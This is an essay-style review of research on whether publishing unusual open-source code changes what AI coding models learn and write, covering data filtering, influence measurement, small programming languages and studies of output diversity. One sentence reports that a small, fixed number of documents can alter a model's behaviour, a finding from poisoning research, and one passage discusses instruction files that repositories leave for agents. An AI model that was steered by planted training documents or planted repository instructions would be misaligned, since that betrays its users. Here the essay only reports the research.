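Some human code reaches a training set in a form its author never wrote. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) trained their model on real code and on five kinds of text that a model had generated from real repositories: code reviews, questions and answers about the code, rewritten versions, dialogues that explain it step by step, and translations into other programming languages. In the first phase, the model trained on the real code three times and the generated text twice. It also trained on code in tutorials and blog posts, so programmers who write about their code have a second way to get it into a training set.

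In the third tier of UltraData-Code, Tu and colleagues turn each selected file into a programming exercise with a task, an analysis, a solution and tests. Replacing half of the selected real code with these exercises raised the test score by another 8.42 points.

Rewriting could increase or reduce range. Suppose a model explains the settings library, writes questions about it and translates it into JavaScript. The library's central idea then appears several times, in more than one language, which an obscure author could not have achieved alone. But a model asked to improve the library may default to the common approach and replace the combined functions with a loop, adding another example of that approach to the training set. Although neither team measured it, rewriting seems likely to preserve algorithms better than surface style, since a rewritten program has to do the same thing but can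 look different.

### What the leading laboratories disclose

All these recipes are public, but the developers of the leading commercial models mostly don't publish theirs. Lozhkov and colleagues complained in 2024 that companies such as OpenAI and Google sold access to their models without disclosing how they developed them. They added that several developers of open-weight models hadn't disclosed their training data either. In 2026, Droste and colleagues wrote that most model releases still documented their training with little more than a total number of tokens. Singhal and colleagues found that reports on leading coding models described midtraining in general terms but rarely explained how developers had built, filtered and weighted the data.

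European law has since led to some disclosure, such as OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra. The summary mentions quality filtering, but that could mean a check that files contain letters, which the settings library would pass, or a minimum of 500 stars, which would exclude it. The public recipes are therefore evidence of what is technically normal, but only indirect evidence of what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google do.

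Closed laboratories may also have code that open projects lack. *CIDR* (2026), a paper on a dataset of industrial software, notes that the main research collections come entirely from public repositories. A company that bought access to private code could train on coding styles that don't appear in published code.

### Who publishes code

Developers can only select training code from what people have put online. According to *Catch-Up and Come Home* (2026), a study of migration among programmers, the number of developers with GitHub accounts grew from about 100 million at the start of 2023 to over 180 million two years later. Many account holders may publish nothing, and they choose whether to state their location, so any map of where code is published from is approximate.

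The available figures suggest that rich countries contribute far more to open source than their share of the world's population would predict. *Reflection on Code Contributor Demographics and Collaboration Patterns in the Rust Community* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of users of the programming language Rust. The United States accounted for 22 per cent of participants, Germany for 12, and China, Britain and France for 6 each. Ten countries, not including India, accounted for about two-thirds of participants. *Mapping GitHub Sponsorships* (2026) studied donations to open-source developers through GitHub and found that the United States accounted for 16.6 per cent of sponsorships and the top six countries for 33.4 per cent. This evidence is weaker because the figures count donors as well as recipients and the researchers could locate only about half the users.

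Politics also affects who can take part. *Write in English, Nobody Understands Your Language Here* (2026), a study of non-English languages in open-source projects, cites a 2019 news report that GitHub had blocked developers in Iran, Syria and Crimea.

Even fewer figures are available on gender. The study of Rust contributors estimated people's gender and found gaps that varied by country and project. In one project, Germany was the leading country, but the researchers identified no women among its contributors.

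Hugging Face acknowledges that most of the human language in The Stack v3, such as in comments, is English. Filters can increase the share of English. When BigCode prepared pull requests for version 2, it removed documentation files that contained non-English text.

Individuals and firms are hard to tell apart. Hugging Face marks each repository that belongs to an organisation, so anyone with the data could count them, but an organisation on GitHub may be a multinational, a university or a few friends. Firms also keep much of their code private, so the programs that run banks and hospitals are likely to be missing, along with what their programmers have learned about maintaining old systems. Many people use their GitHub pages to impress employers, so some may prefer to publish code that looks conventional.

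These gaps limit what any filter can achieve. If few programmers publish membership software in countries where people often have only one name, deduplication cannot add the missing programs.

### Which rules widen the range

Rules that limit how much of the same kind of material is included tend to make a training set more varied. Deduplication limits copied files, the caps limit bulky formats, and BigCode's sampling limits busy projects. Rules that use popularity, professional structure or a model's rating as a sign of quality tend to make the set less varied, because unusual work is at a disadvantage on each measure. Giving more weight to Python also narrows the mix of languages, though it may increase an unusual Python library's share of the collection.

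The narrower rules often apply to smaller, later stages of training. Droste and colleagues deliberately began with a diverse mixture, then moved to a smaller selection of what they considered the best material. NVIDIA likewise applies its structural test after pre-training. A library can therefore be included in the first stage but left out of later ones, when developers concentrate on the abilities they most want in the finished product.

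The settings library would enter The Stack v3 and probably the broad tier of UltraData-Code. If closed laboratories collect code about as broadly as the open projects do, the 80 per cent chance used earlier as an illustration looks reasonable, or even a little low, for permissively licensed code on GitHub. If the laboratories also follow the open projects' licence rules, that figure would be much too high for copyleft code. A developer could improve a GPL library's chances by switching it to MIT, but would give up the condition that others share their changes.

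## How much one author's code can change a model

The settings library would probably get into a training set. For the pluralist argument to work, the library must also change what the model writes (the Influence premise), and that change must add to the model's range (the Widening premise). Both premises depend on how much other code in the training set does the same job.

### One repository's share

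Take a repository of 100,000 tokens, twenty times the size of the settings library, and a training set of 5 trillion tokens, about the size of The Stack v3. The repository's share is

100,000 / 5,000,000,000,000 = 0.00000002,

or two parts in 100 million. Now suppose the repository controls an unusual kind of loom, and the whole training set contains only 2 million tokens of code about such looms. The repository makes up 5 per cent of that.

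The second figure matters more because a model predicts each token from the ones before it. After a request for a loom controller, code for looms predicts the next token much better than code for tax returns does. Training therefore makes the answer depend mostly on sources that resemble the request.

Some niches are this small. For *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026) collected recent public code in two young programming languages, with 28.2 million tokens of Gleam from 2,159 repositories and 13.1 million tokens of MoonBit from 262. A repository of 100,000 tokens would make up about 0.4 per cent of the Gleam code or 0.8 per cent of the MoonBit code, and a much larger share of the code for any one task.

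Many Python programs already read settings. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model uses each approach as often as it occurs in the relevant training code, and that this code contains 10,000 settings readers that use a loop and 20 that combine small functions. The combined functions then have a share of 20/10,020, or 0.200 per cent. The new library raises this to 21/10,021, or 0.210 per cent. If the programmer had published one more loop instead, the share would have fallen from 0.19960 to 0.19958 per cent, so one more typical program does narrow the range of approaches, but only very slightly.

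An extra 0.01 percentage points could still matter if enough people asked, because about 100 more people in every million would receive the combined functions. But this assumes that the finished model reproduces small differences in its training data, and a model that favours popular approaches may not.

### What influence means and why it is hard to measure

Researchers define the influence of a source as the difference between training a model with it and training the same model without it. For an output y and a prompt x, one way to write this is

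influence = log p(y | x, trained with the source) − log p(y | x, trained without it).

A positive number means that the source made the output more likely. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that getting the exact number requires retraining the model, which *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) calls intractable in most practical settings. A company would have to train 173 million extra models to measure the influence of each repository in The Stack v3 separately.

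Even small experiments take a lot of computation. *LoRIF* (2026) tested the effect of removing each of 50 examples, one at a time, from the training data of GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards. Chance also affects training, for instance through the random starting values of the parameters, so a single comparison could mislead. The study therefore used 50 different random starts. For each one, it trained one model on all the data and 50 models with one example missing, which took 50 × 51 = 2,550 training runs.

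Most researchers therefore estimate influence without retraining. One common method, the influence function, calculates how giving an example slightly more weight would shift the finished model's parameters, and whether that shift would make a given output more or less likely. These estimates get worse when the model can learn the same thing from several examples, according to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*.

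Repetition also complicates the definition of influence. If ten libraries use the same technique, removing any one from the training data may not change the model, so each has an influence of about zero. Removing all ten could leave the model without the technique, so the individual influences do not add up to the combined influence.

### Evidence from bugs and flawed code

Researchers have mostly studied how mistakes pass from training data to output, because mistakes are easier to identify than styles. In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) took 16,899 one-statement bugs from Java projects, along with their fixes. They checked whether the buggy and fixed versions were in The Stack v2, a dataset of code, then tested models trained on it. One test used perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a piece of code. The table shows how often StarCoder2-7B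 predicted the fix better than the bug.

| Version in The Stack v2 | Number of pairs | Fix less surprising |
|---|---|---|
| Only the fix | 2,335 | 62% |
| Neither | 11,286 | 57% |
| Both | 2,169 | 51% |
| Only the bug | 1,109 | 44% |

The 18-percentage-point gap between the first and last rows suggests that exposure matters, but the result depends on the measure. When the researchers instead compared the least likely token in each version, the model favoured the fix in 68 per cent of the fix-only pairs and 78 per cent of the bug-only pairs.

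They also gave each model the code that came before the bug and had it write five continuations. The models reproduced bugs more often than fixes in every group, and most often when only the bug had been in the data. Having only the fix in the data barely helped.

This is weaker evidence than a comparison with and without a source, because the researchers could not choose which code the models had seen. The bugs in the bug-only group had survived for an average of 14,152 recorded changes to their projects, compared with 6,169 for all the bugs, so they may have been natural-looking mistakes that a model might make without having seen them. Some snippets also occurred dozens or hundreds of times in the data, so the models had often seen much more than one author's copy.

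One result seems to fit what the share calculation predicts for a crowded field. For bugs involving a wrong unary operator, such as a missing "not", the model Mellum-4B favoured the buggy version in 18 of 23 pairs, even though The Stack v2 contained only the fix. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that the buggy pattern may be much more common in code generally, so that a little exposure to the fix could not outweigh it. More common patterns would outweigh an unusual library's code in the same way.

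*Quality In, Quality Out* (Improta, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) compares training a model with and without flawed code. The researchers fine-tuned a small model (trained an existing model further) on 4.4 million Python functions. An automatic checker found flaws in 4.98 per cent of them. Of the 551,641 functions the model then wrote, 5.85 per cent had flaws. The researchers removed the flawed functions from the dataset, along with a smaller number that were not valid Python, and repeated the experiment. The share of flawed output fell to 2.16 per cent, while the model's score on a standard programming test hardly changed.

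Many of these flaws were habits rather than outright errors. The most common bad practice in the training data was opening a file without specifying its character encoding. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that a habit shared by many programmers affects what a model writes.

The result is much weaker evidence that an individual can change a model. Fine-tuning on the cleaned dataset, which lacked 219,723 flawed functions from the original, led to about 20,000 fewer flawed functions in the output. If each missing function had contributed equally, a programmer who wrote 100 of them would have been responsible for about nine flawed functions in more than half a million generated. Each example also has more influence in fine-tuning than it would in a pre-training set thousands of times larger.

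The model didn't reproduce flaws in the same proportions as its training data either. Bad practices made up 53 per cent of the flaws in the training data but 25 per cent of those in the output, while problems that make code harder to maintain rose from 20 to 65 per cent. The assumption of proportionality behind the share calculation can therefore be quite wrong for any particular habit.

### How often something must appear

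Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, tested how rare a pattern can be before models fail to learn it. They trained models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text with artificial tasks inserted. In one task, the model had to work out a hidden order among 100 arbitrary tokens from examples that each compared two of them. The lowest frequency they tested was 2.4 in 100 million, close to the share of the 100,000-token repository. The larger models learned rarer tasks than the smaller ones did.

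That is encouraging for unusual authors, since the leading commercial models are far larger than any in the experiment. But even at the lowest frequency, one example in every ten batches of text, a full training run contained about 5,000 examples, while the settings library has only a dozen small functions. The task was also much simpler than learning a programming technique.

Huang and colleagues explain the result with a simplified mathematical model. Each feature that a model could learn has a utility

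u = π × λ,

where π is how often the task occurs and λ is how much the feature improves the model's predictions when it does. A model with room for N features ends up with the N that have the highest utility. In a small model, training on common tasks overwrites what the model has just learned about a rare one before the next example arrives. A larger model has room to keep it.

By this reasoning, the idea of combining small functions is more likely to affect a model than the library's other peculiarities. The idea also appears in Haskell and Scala code, so it occurs far more often than the library does, and learning it helps a model predict that code. A naming scheme that only this programmer uses would be rare and wouldn't help a model predict anyone else's code.

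The timing of examples matters too. When Huang and colleagues inserted 100 examples in every hundredth batch instead of one in every batch, keeping the total the same, the models learned the task less well. Models may therefore learn a technique better if it appears in several repositories scattered through the training set, which is another reason a group of authors can achieve more than a single author.

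Studies of factual knowledge show that how often a fact appears in training data affects whether a model learns it, but doesn't fully determine it. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) found that frequency was the strongest predictor of what models learned during continued pre-training, and that models gained little or nothing on rarely mentioned subjects. In *LMEnt* (2025), however, models learned some facts after seeing them one to ten times and forgot some that they had seen more than 1,000 times. Anthropic and its research partners found in 2025 that a small, fixed number of documents can alter a model's behaviour.

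### Copying and learning a technique

A model could learn to reproduce the settings library's text, or it could learn the library's technique of building programs from small combined functions and use it for something else, such as a program that reads recipes. Only the second gives users a new approach to their own problems.

*Are AI Coders Snitches?* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes software engineers' standard classification of copied code. In the first type, two pieces of code differ only in layout and comments. In the second, names may differ too, and in the third, so may some statements. In the fourth, the two pieces may look quite different but do the same job. The recipe reader would fit none of these types, since both its text and its job would be new. A search for copied code could therefore miss a library's influence completely.

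Models seldom copy text they have seen only once or twice. Li and colleagues note that training usually processes each sample just once, which leaves only a weak trace in the parameters. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model recalled the details of academic papers almost word for word only when the papers had more than 1,248 citations. The study used citations as a rough guide to how often the details had occurred in training. A library with eleven stars is unlikely to be repeated nearly that often.

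Models seem to learn techniques from many documents at once. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) estimated which training documents had influenced a model's answers. Individual documents usually had less influence on answers that required mathematical reasoning than on factual ones. But a document that influenced the answer to one math problem tended to influence answers to others of the same kind, which suggests that the model had learned a procedure from it.

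An individual author is most likely to influence what a model learns about facts that only their repository contains, such as the names of their library's functions. This is a problem for the pluralist argument, which depends on authors influencing the model's technique, where each author's contribution mixes with everyone else's.

A repository can also leave a visible trace in a model's vocabulary without teaching the model anything. Developers build this vocabulary of tokens from a sample of text before pre-training. The usual procedure starts with single bytes and repeatedly joins the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often. Because it counts occurrences rather than repositories, an odd name repeated thousands of times in a single project can end up in the vocabulary.

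A single project's code can add its own names to a model's vocabulary. In *From Where Words Come*, Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov (2026) built a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens from 36,052 code files. The first 5,000 tokens created included pieces of the name PHPFHIR, from a single PHP project, and "chordie", from a repository of guitar tools. The researchers then trained a small model with this vocabulary and prompted it to repeat the 646 tokens that it seemed to have learned least about, and it failed on 640 of them.

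Their remedy was to choose pairs by

priority = F × log R × L,

where F is the number of times a pair occurs, R the number of repositories that contain it and L the number of programming languages. A pair from a single repository gets a priority of zero because log 1 is zero. With the new vocabulary, the number of failures fell to 44. The rule looks hostile to unusual projects, but it probably costs them little. Their code stays in the training set, and the model can still spell their names from shorter tokens.

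### How languages help one another

Code can also influence what a model writes in another programming language. In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) carried out more than 1,000 training runs with seven widely used languages. In one set of experiments, they trained one model twice on the same 64 billion tokens in one language, and another model once on those tokens plus 64 billion tokens in a second language. They then compared how well the two models predicted new code in the first language.

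For six of the seven languages, adding any of the others worked better than repeating the same text. Java gained most, improving by about 20 per cent when the second language was C#, a similar language. Python was the exception. Adding Java helped it slightly, but each of the other five languages made the predictions about 1 to 3 per cent worse.

Training on large programming languages can also improve a model's performance in small ones. *Beyond Language Boundaries* (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on Java and Python improved its performance in Kotlin, Haskell, Swift and AppleScript. Giagnorio and colleagues report that models did better in Lua than in R, although R has almost twice as many repositories. This may be because Lua is more like Python.

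These findings suggest that a repository might help a wider group of people, but they measure only competence. A model that predicts Java better may simply have become better at the usual way of writing Java. The findings also don't show that a model preserves a small language's own style. A model that learned most of its Haskell from Python might write Haskell that works but seems strange to a Haskell programmer.

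### Small languages

One author's code is most likely to change a model if it is written in a programming language that few people use. Pharo, a descendant of the 1970s language Smalltalk, has about 2,000 public repositories on GitHub, whereas Python has about 26 million. In *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language*, Kier, Zaitsev and colleagues (2026) selected 415 Pharo repositories that had an MIT licence and worked with recent versions of the language, then trained several small open-weight models further on code from those repositories.

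In the more realistic of two tests based on a standard set of problems, models completed code from an arbitrary point. The best small model, with 7 billion parameters, improved from 45.2 to 52.8 per cent. That was higher than the scores of a model with 480 billion parameters (45.1 per cent) and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model from 2025 (51.5 per cent). In the other test, which removed complete units of code, the two large models still scored higher.

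An average repository made up about a quarter of one per cent of the Pharo collection, a larger share than any Python author could expect in a general training set. The researchers excluded repositories without a licence. Each repository's share was this large because the researchers trained on Pharo alone at the end. The same repositories would have less effect if a company mixed them into trillions of tokens of other code. Publishing in a small language may therefore contribute most to pluralism by letting somebody build a specialised model.

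Giagnorio and colleagues found a similar effect with the programming languages Gleam and MoonBit. Four models, already dated by 2026, solved at most about 1 per cent of hard problems in either language. Further training on the public code raised the share to about 15 per cent for the open-weight models they trained, and a method that restored these models' ability to follow instructions raised it above 25 per cent.

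Stronger models may need fewer examples. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested coding agents, models that can edit files and run programs, on four deliberately strange languages. Python has between 340 and over 60,000 times as many repositories as these languages, according to *EsoLang-Bench* (2026). One agent, running GPT-5.4, solved an average of 99.7 per cent of the problems.

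In Brainfuck, a language with only eight commands, the agent solved 79 of 80 problems, largely by writing Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code. It solved only 29 when it had to write Brainfuck directly. So a capable agent can work in a language that hardly anyone has published in, which weakens the claim that each small language depends on its authors for basic coverage. Those authors may still be needed to show how people who know the language well like to write it.

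### Code that agents read while they work

Published code can now affect what a model writes without being used in training. An agent can open a repository, read it and use what it finds straight away. The repository is then part of the perhaps tens of thousands of tokens the agent has read for the task, rather than the trillions used in training. The settings library's 5,000 tokens could easily be a tenth of the total.

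Sharma and colleagues show how large the effect can be. They tested weaker agents with no help, with written advice based on the strongest agents' strategy, and with that advice plus a small library of helper code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 of the 80 Brainfuck problems with no help, 12 with the advice, and 64 with the library added. GPT-5.4 mini solved 5, 8 and 53, while Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the three, hardly improved. The researchers derived the library from stronger models' work and gave it directly to the agents, whereas a public repository would help only if an agent found it and recognised its value.

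Code examples in a prompt can help in the same way. When Giagnorio and colleagues added five similar Gleam functions to each request, GPT-4o's score on one set of easy problems rose from 7.6 to 15.5 per cent. Overall, code examples also worked slightly better than extracts from the languages' documentation.

*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) found instruction files for agents in 26.3 per cent of 22,854 popular, active repositories, and in 59.6 per cent of those with the most stars. The settings library's author could add such a file and tell agents to build every new feature from small combined functions. Explaining why would help, because an agent given only the rule may not recognise where else the idea would be useful. Of the instructions Zarzycki analysed, 74 per cent gave no reason.

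Agents can also work out conventions that nobody has written down. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a method that proposes a convention and checks it against the rest of the project's code. In Jinja, a Python library for filling in templates, the method identified two functions that catch different errors but respond to them in the same way. An agent using a method like this could add to the settings library in that library's style without instructions.

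This second route bypasses the rules for selecting training data, so an agent can read a GPL library that The Stack excludes. But it leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the next user benefits only if their agent opens the same repository. For a library with eleven stars, that will probably happen only if somebody already knows about it.

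## Whether models write with the range of the code they learned from

An agent that opens the settings library can follow its style for one task. But most people who ask for a program get code that the model writes from what it learned in training. For them, the argument for publishing code holds only if the variety in the training data reaches the model's output (the Expression premise). Researchers have tested this by comparing how varied many people's solutions to a programming problem are with how varied a model's solutions are when it is asked to solve the same problem many times.

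### Measuring variety

Simply counting the different programs in a set would not tell anyone much, because two programs that differed by one variable name would count as two. The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in 2022, allows for similarity. It starts with a similarity for each pair of programs, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. For n programs, these numbers form an n × n matrix with 1s on the diagonal. Dividing every entry by n gives a matrix whose eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ, add up to 1, so they behave like shares. If the set consisted of a few groups, with identical programs inside each group and nothing in common between groups, the eigenvalues above zero would be the groups' shares of the set. The score is

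Vendi = exp(−Σ λ log λ),

with natural logarithms. It runs from 1, when all the programs are identical, to n, when they have nothing in common, so it works as an effective number of different programs.

For two programs with a similarity of 0.5, the similarity matrix divided by two has 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.25 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 and 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, so the score is exp(0.216 + 0.347), or about 1.75.

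The result depends heavily on how similarity is measured. A method that compares just the text would give a high diversity score to a hundred loops that differ only in their variable names. The score also tends to rise with the number of programs, so a fair comparison needs sets of equal size.

### People and models on the same problems

In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024) coined the term "generative monoculture" for cases where some attribute of a model's output, such as the algorithm a program uses, varies less than it does in the human-written training data. To test for it in code, they took 100 easy problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, with 20 correct human solutions to each. They collected at least 20 correct solutions per problem from GPT-4 and from Claude 3 Sonnet.

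The models used a narrower range of algorithms than the people did. Plagiarism software also gave the models' programs very high scores for similarity, while the human solutions scored zero on every problem. But the models' attempts were correct more than twice as often as the human submissions, and their correct programs generally ran faster and used less memory. Some of the missing variety was therefore slow code that few users would want.

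Jangra and Muresan (2026), in *DivAlgo*, ran a much larger experiment. They had 24 models attempt 1,000 contest problems in C++, 50 times each, and kept the programs that passed the tests. They compared these with about 27 correct human solutions per problem. To judge similarity, they trained a small model to predict whether two programs used the same algorithm, using labels from three commercial models.

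The human solutions had an average Vendi score of 14.27. The highest-scoring model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, reached 4.84, even though it supplied about 43 correct programs per problem.

Jangra and Muresan write in their abstract that models capture about 31 per cent of human diversity, but 4.84 divided by 14.27 is 34 per cent. The lower figure comes from a fairer comparison, with equal numbers of human and model solutions for each problem, in which Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 4.18 and the people scored 13.29.

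The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, had a higher ratio, scoring 3.04 against 3.59 for people, or 85 per cent. However, it solved only 49 of the problems more than once, and the comparison used about eight solutions to each, too few to show much of the variation among people. With larger samples, people keep adding new solutions while models mostly repeat themselves, so the ratio changes with sample size. The 31 per cent figure is for one strong model at about 25 solutions per problem.

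There are reasons to treat the exact numbers with caution:

- The similarity measure is rough. Given one pair of programs that a panel of six commercial models considered different and one pair that it considered alike, the measure ranks them correctly about 73 per cent of the time, where guessing would manage 50.
- Jangra and Muresan do not make clear how they chose the 27 or so human solutions from an average of 176 per problem. Elsewhere in the project they used a filter that looks for unlike solutions. If they used it here too, the human score is too high.
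- The problems are short puzzles in one language, and 22 of the 24 models have open weights. Many of those are small or several years old, and none of the 24 is a Claude or GPT model.

The roughness of the measure probably doesn't explain a threefold gap on its own, and Wu and colleagues found a gap in the same direction with different models, problems and measures. The size of the gap is much less certain for the leading models, or for everyday programs such as a settings reader.

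### Which approach the models choose

For each problem, Jangra and Muresan also picked two human solutions that used clearly different approaches. They then measured how often people and models wrote solutions close to each one. The models tended to favour whichever approach was more popular with people, with an average correlation of 0.695.

This correlation alone does not show narrowing, because a model that copied people's proportions perfectly would have a correlation of 1 and be pluralistic in the distributional sense. But the low Vendi scores suggest that models choose the popular approach more often than people do.

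Different models also have similar preferences, which limits how much range a user gains by using several. When Jangra and Muresan pooled the ordinary output of all 24 models, the score at matched sample size rose from 4.32 for the best single model to 6.69, about half the human score. Switching freely among the models would add less range than asking one good model for alternatives.

The table shows the results of different ways of prompting, with sample sizes matched to the human solutions. Most rows are for Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google.

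| Source of the programs | Vendi score |
|---|---|
| Gemma, low randomness (temperature 0.2) | 3.42 |
| Gemma, usual setting (temperature 0.8) | 4.14 |
| Gemma, high randomness (temperature 1.2) | 4.58 |
| All 24 models pooled, usual setting | 6.69 |
| Gemma, five solutions requested in one reply | 7.45 |
| Gemma, repeated requests for a different approach | 8.83 |
| Three models pooled, varied requests | 9.53 |
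| People | about 13 to 14 |

Temperature controls how often a model picks a less probable token. Raising it made the programs only slightly more varied, presumably because many of the extra differences were in details. Repeatedly asking for a different solution increased variety far more. After solving a problem, the model was given its earlier solutions and had to write another with a fundamentally different approach, repeating this until it had five solutions. On the 412 problems with at least 25 correct solutions from both Gemma and people, this method reached 70.5 per cent of the human score when 25 solutions from each were compared.

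So the model can write a much wider range of programs than it does by default. The person asking doesn't need to know the alternatives. The volunteer at the swimming club, who has never heard of a log that preserves every change, could still ask for a completely different design, or use a product that makes that request automatically. Asking for different designs reduced Gemma's share of correct programs only slightly, from 76.8 to 74.2 per cent. For Phi-4, a weaker model, the share fell from 31.4 to 24.0 per cent.

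Naming an approach worked less well. When Jangra and Muresan asked for the approach a model already favoured, 93.8 per cent of its programs matched that approach, compared with 91.5 per cent without the instruction. When they asked for the other human approach, the match rose from 15.4 to 34.7 per cent, so most of the programs still did not follow the instruction. A model like this is only weakly steerable, even when the programmer knows which approach to request.

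Another test checked whether ten programs written by Gemma included at least one match for each of the two human solutions. The same check was run on ten other human solutions to the problem for comparison.

| How the two human solutions differed | Usual request | Approaches named | Repeated requests | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall strategy | 28% | 47% | 61% | 70% |
| Technique within the strategy | 22% | 41% | 38% | 59% |
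| Data structure only | 10% | 16% | 23% | 80% |

A data structure is the form in which a program holds its information, such as a list or a tree. With repeated requests, Gemma came fairly close to people on overall strategy but remained far behind on the finer choice of data structure. That is discouraging for the settings library, whose dozen small functions also do a familiar job in a slightly different way, but nobody has run the same test on programming style.

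Some of the range in a model's code comes from irrelevant details in the request. Jangra and Muresan cite work by Narula, Rafique and Bindschaedler, who found that adding details such as a team name or a colour theme could substantially change which kind of algorithm a model chose. A user might therefore get an unusual program by accident.

### Languages, libraries and the shape of programs

Contest problems leave out several choices that matter in ordinary work, including which programming language and libraries to use. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* tested both choices with eight models that are now old, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

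The library test used 525 Python tasks with reference solutions. The models used NumPy, a library for calculating with large arrays of numbers, in responses to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution did not use it. They seldom used newer libraries. They used pandas, a library from 2010 for handling tables of data, in 58 per cent of the tasks, but never used Polars, a similar library from 2020 that was gaining GitHub stars twice as fast.

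Each model used 32 to 39 different libraries, about as many as the reference solutions, which used 34 between them. The study also treats the models' totals as a sign of low diversity, because thousands of libraries are in common use. But the models stand out more for how often they used the same few libraries.

For the language test, the researchers described five projects for which Python is usually a poor choice because the program has to be fast or work closely with the computer's hardware. One was a trading platform on which delays cost money. The researchers asked each model to start each project 100 times. Python was the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project (58 per cent). No model ever used Rust, a language designed for speed and safe use of memory.

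When asked separately to rank the best languages for the same projects, the models gave top place to the language they had used most in only 7 of 40 cases. They could often recommend a better language than the one they used by default. More published Rust code might not have changed this, because the models had already learned enough about Rust to recommend it.

Newer models choose Python less often. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, 200 finished programs without their source code and asked them to write programs that behaved the same way, in any language. Over 1,800 runs, the models chose Python 36 per cent of the time, Rust 25 per cent and Go 20 per cent. The two studies aren't directly comparable, since most of the original programs were in Rust, Go, C or C++, and the models may have inferred the language from a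 program's behaviour or documentation. Still, the models in the earlier study never chose Rust.

Yang and colleagues also compared how the programs were structured. Among attempts that passed at least three-quarters of the tests, the models' versions had a median of 3 files, against 15 in the originals. GPT-5.4's programs had a median of 9 functions, against 88 in the originals, and Claude Opus 4.7's had 39, against 133. The models' functions were also longer. Part of the difference must come from features the models left out, since none of the attempts was complete. But writing fewer, longer functions is the opposite of the approach in the settings library, which consists of many tiny ones.

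Coding agents that work in existing projects use a wide range of libraries. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 changes that agents proposed to popular GitHub projects and found that they imported 3,988 different external libraries. However, only 1.3 per cent of the changes added a new library to a project's list of requirements, so in most cases the agents were probably using what the project already had, and the variety came from the people who had set up those projects. Agents that follow a project's existing choices preserve the differences between projects, but in a new project they have no such choices to follow.

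*What Fable Actually Chooses* examines which tools Claude Fable 5 picks for new projects. Amplifying, a company that sells similar tests to the makers of programming tools, asked the model to add features to four small starter projects without saying which tools to use. When the model named a tool for automated testing and release, it chose GitHub Actions all 55 times, and for payments it chose Stripe all 21 times. Many other choices were less uniform, and in 13 of 20 categories the most common choice depended on the kind of project.

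Fable 5 also wrote its own code more often than older models did. Custom code made up 21.4 per cent of its choices, against 11 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When asked to add a cache, which stores recent results so that a program doesn't have to compute them again, Sonnet 4.5 never wrote its own. Fable 5 did so 16 times out of 28, and each time left a note naming Redis as the eventual replacement. Custom code reduces dependence on a few suppliers, but it isn't necessarily varied, because the model may write much the same cache for every user.

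### Where the range is lost

A narrow default could have arisen in pre-training, if the model never learned the rarer approaches, or in post-training, if it learned them and then stopped using them. To find out which, researchers need versions of the same model from every stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) uses Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers have released these versions and the training data.

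Two finished versions of Olmo 3 were trained first on example answers, then on pairs in which one answer was better than the other, and finally with reinforcement learning. The Think version reasons at length before it answers, and the Instruct version answers directly. A third group of models went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning.

Karouzos and colleagues had each model answer every prompt 16 times and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives each model's average over 15 tasks as a percentage of the base model's average.

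| Version | After example answers | After preference pairs | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | 93% |

The finished models therefore kept little more than a third of the base model's variety. Nearly all of the Think version's loss came in the first stage, when it was trained on about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models. The Instruct version started from that narrowed model and regained some variety by training on answers from more sources, then lost it again in the next stage. Switching off the Think version's reasoning made it less accurate but did not restore the variety.

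This matters for authors because much of the material in the first stage came from other models. The settings library can affect that stage only indirectly, if the models that write the examples have learned its technique and use it. If those models default to the loop, the new model gets thousands more examples of it, regardless of what programmers have published.

But the averages overstate the loss for code. Only 3 of the 15 tasks involved programming, and the others included summaries, stories and questions about values. Base models also write many wrong programs, which add unwanted variety. To account for this, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among correct answers only. Less than 10 per cent of the loss remained on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, and 38 per cent remained on MBPP, a similar set. By this measure, most of the narrowing in code came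 from removing mistakes.

The measure may miss some narrowing because it is based on the overall meaning of a text, and correct solutions to the same problem mean much the same thing. When the researchers compared the structure of correct programs, they found the Think version's solutions more uniform than the base model's. But the figures they quote for the two models come from different problem sets, so the size of the difference is unclear.

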